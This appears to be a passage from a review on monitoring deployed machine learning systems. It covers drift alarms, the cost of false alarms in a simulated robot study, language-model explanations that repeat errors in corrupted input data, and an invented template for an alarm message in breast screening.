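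The same alarm can also require different responses. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose records show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. If the shop is running a campaign aimed at older customers, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, someone must repair them. Neither a p-value nor an attribution that identifies page visits as the changed feature distinguishes these cases.

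Some methods from earlier sections could help, but none of the focus group participants used causal graphs in production to trace shifts to their causes. Most found causes by hand, often by asking colleagues who knew the business. One team reduced false positives by treating a shift as important only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions.

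Practitioners also want recommendations for resolving problems. These were among the improvements requested in a survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025). The survey also found that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. An explanation in a separate tool may just be one more thing to check. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that explanations are most useful when built into software that analysts already use.

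### When is an alarm worth acting on?

An accurate alarm can come too late to help, and a false one can interrupt a task that was going well. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. They saved the simulation's state every few steps so they could return to the same moment and compare different responses. The experiment involved no human operators or explanations, but alarms with explanations can be evaluated the same way.

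The responses included letting the robot continue and running a fixed recovery script, in which the arm stopped, released any object it was holding and backed away. The team counted a failed attempt as recoverable if, at some moment during it, a cautious estimate of the robot's chance of success was at least 50%. In one of the two main conditions, 14 of the 66 failed attempts were recoverable by letting the robot continue, and 34 were recoverable when the script was also an option. But in tests with a weakened version of the same network, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 50 to 43 out of 51.

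The team also calculated the value of stopping an attempt and starting again, counting the time for a typical successful attempt as equivalent to 0.1 resets. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. Of every 1,000 attempts, about 137 failed, and the monitor caught 121 of these. Stopping them early saved time worth 11 resets. But the monitor also interrupted 63 attempts that would have succeeded. Each interruption wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt, for a total of 78. Stopping on this monitor's alarms was therefore much worse than never intervening.

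The monitor interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts, but to break even it could interrupt at most 1.0%. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would break even only if it interrupted at most about 3% of successful attempts.

In the two main conditions, where the networks failed in 11% to 14% of attempts, none of the four types of monitor showed a lower cost than never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the monitors' extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still showed no benefit. When a weakened network failed in 34% of attempts, one type of monitor reduced the cost slightly. The value of an alarm therefore depends on how often failures occur and what the operator can do about them.

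AUROC measures ranking. It doesn't reflect when the alarm comes, how many false alarms the chosen threshold causes, or what a response costs. On five standard measures of detection and timing, three of them versions of AUROC, the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons. But when judged by cost, no monitor did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

AUROC was also misleading because every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so attempt length alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1. The progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64 when the team used only the early part of each attempt.

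AUROC is still useful for comparing anomaly scores during development. Before deployment, an engineer should also compare the expected benefit of correct alarms with the expected harm of false ones. If a correct alarm does ten times as much good as a false one does harm, acting on every alarm is worthwhile when more than one alarm in eleven is correct. The robot monitors did badly partly because the researchers chose a large penalty for a reset relative to the time it saves. A second look at an X-ray may take little effort compared with the harm of the error it prevents. An explanation adds value if it helps the operator dismiss false alarms or choose a less disruptive response.

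### Fluent but wrong explanations

Language models can turn a monitor's numbers into readable sentences, but the sentences may be wrong. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* with a program that estimates German electricity demand every hour and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model explained the program's action in one sentence.

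The team added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive demand readings, which pushed the program's estimate up by as much as 490 megawatts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each explained all ten steps, and none of the 30 explanations mentioned that the readings might be wrong. GPT-4o described one action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". This matched the data GPT-4o had received, but the uptick was partly false.

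Language models might still be able to notice such errors, despite this result. The models saw only one time step at a time, and the prompt told them to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. The shift was also only slightly larger than the program's usual error of about 403 megawatts, and the team did not check whether a simple statistical detector would have caught it. The most likely lesson is that an explanation based only on a system's own data will repeat the errors in that data.

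In another test, the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner rated an alternative more highly. The three models justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of cases. The prompt had asked why the program chose the action, and that wording implies the choice was right. Newer models have since replaced these three. Raval and colleagues did not test any remedies or include human participants, so it is unknown whether operators would have believed the explanations. The novices' trust in fluent text in Rajhans's experiment suggests that some would.

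Singh and colleagues describe one way to reduce overreliance, which is to delay the AI's recommendation until people have thought about the case. But experienced analysts may then ignore good advice. Singh and colleagues' own assistant shows evidence for and against each possibility, without giving a verdict that people might simply accept.

### An example of an alarm message

In this invented example, a breast screening service uses AI to recommend which women to recall for further tests. Its input monitor detects a change and sends the lead radiologist this message:

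| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Since Monday, the AI has recommended recall for 24 of 200 women screened in room 2 (12%). The usual rate is 6%. Images from room 2 are also sharper than before. Room 1 shows neither change. |
| Likely cause | The machine in room 2 received new image-processing software on Sunday evening. |
| Uncertainty | There are no biopsy results yet, so we do not know whether the extra recalls are correct. The women's ages are as usual, but other differences between patients are possible. |
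| Next step | Please read images from room 2 without the AI score for now. The physicist on duty will check the AI's threshold on these images and report to you by Thursday. |

If nothing had changed, chance would produce 24 or more recalls in about one batch in 1,000. The message leaves out this p-value and gives the counts, which a radiologist can compare directly with normal practice. It combines two signals, the recall rate and the sharpness, as the focus group team did to reduce false positives. It also omits the features that did not help explain the alarm, since participants in the ContextBuddy experiment made better decisions when they saw a selection of the data.

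The monitor finds the likely cause by matching the date of the change with the date of an update in the service's maintenance log, which the teams in the focus groups had to do by hand. The comparison with room 1 helps rule out a cause in the outside world, the last step in the causal maps of Leest and colleagues, because a change in the local population would probably affect both rooms. The cause is labelled "likely" in the message because the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

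The statement of uncertainty is meant to counter automation bias. Without it, a radiologist might conclude that the extra recalls were errors caused by the software update, or that sharper images had revealed more cancers. The monitor provides no evidence for either conclusion. The message is a fixed template filled with measured values and log entries, so no language model can add a plausible but unsupported cause.

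The next step follows Hodge and colleagues' advice that a plan for responding to alarms should cover immediate action, impact assessment, and a remedy. The immediate action is deliberately mild, so if the alarm is false, the radiologists lose the AI's help in one room for a few days. Closing the room would delay appointments. The message also identifies who will act. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that warnings from running systems are rarely connected to the people accountable for them.

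The physicist needs more detail than the radiologist, including the test results for each feature, example images from before and after the update, and the software version numbers. A link in the message can open these on a second page, like the expandable display that gave the highest accuracy in Rajhans's experiment.
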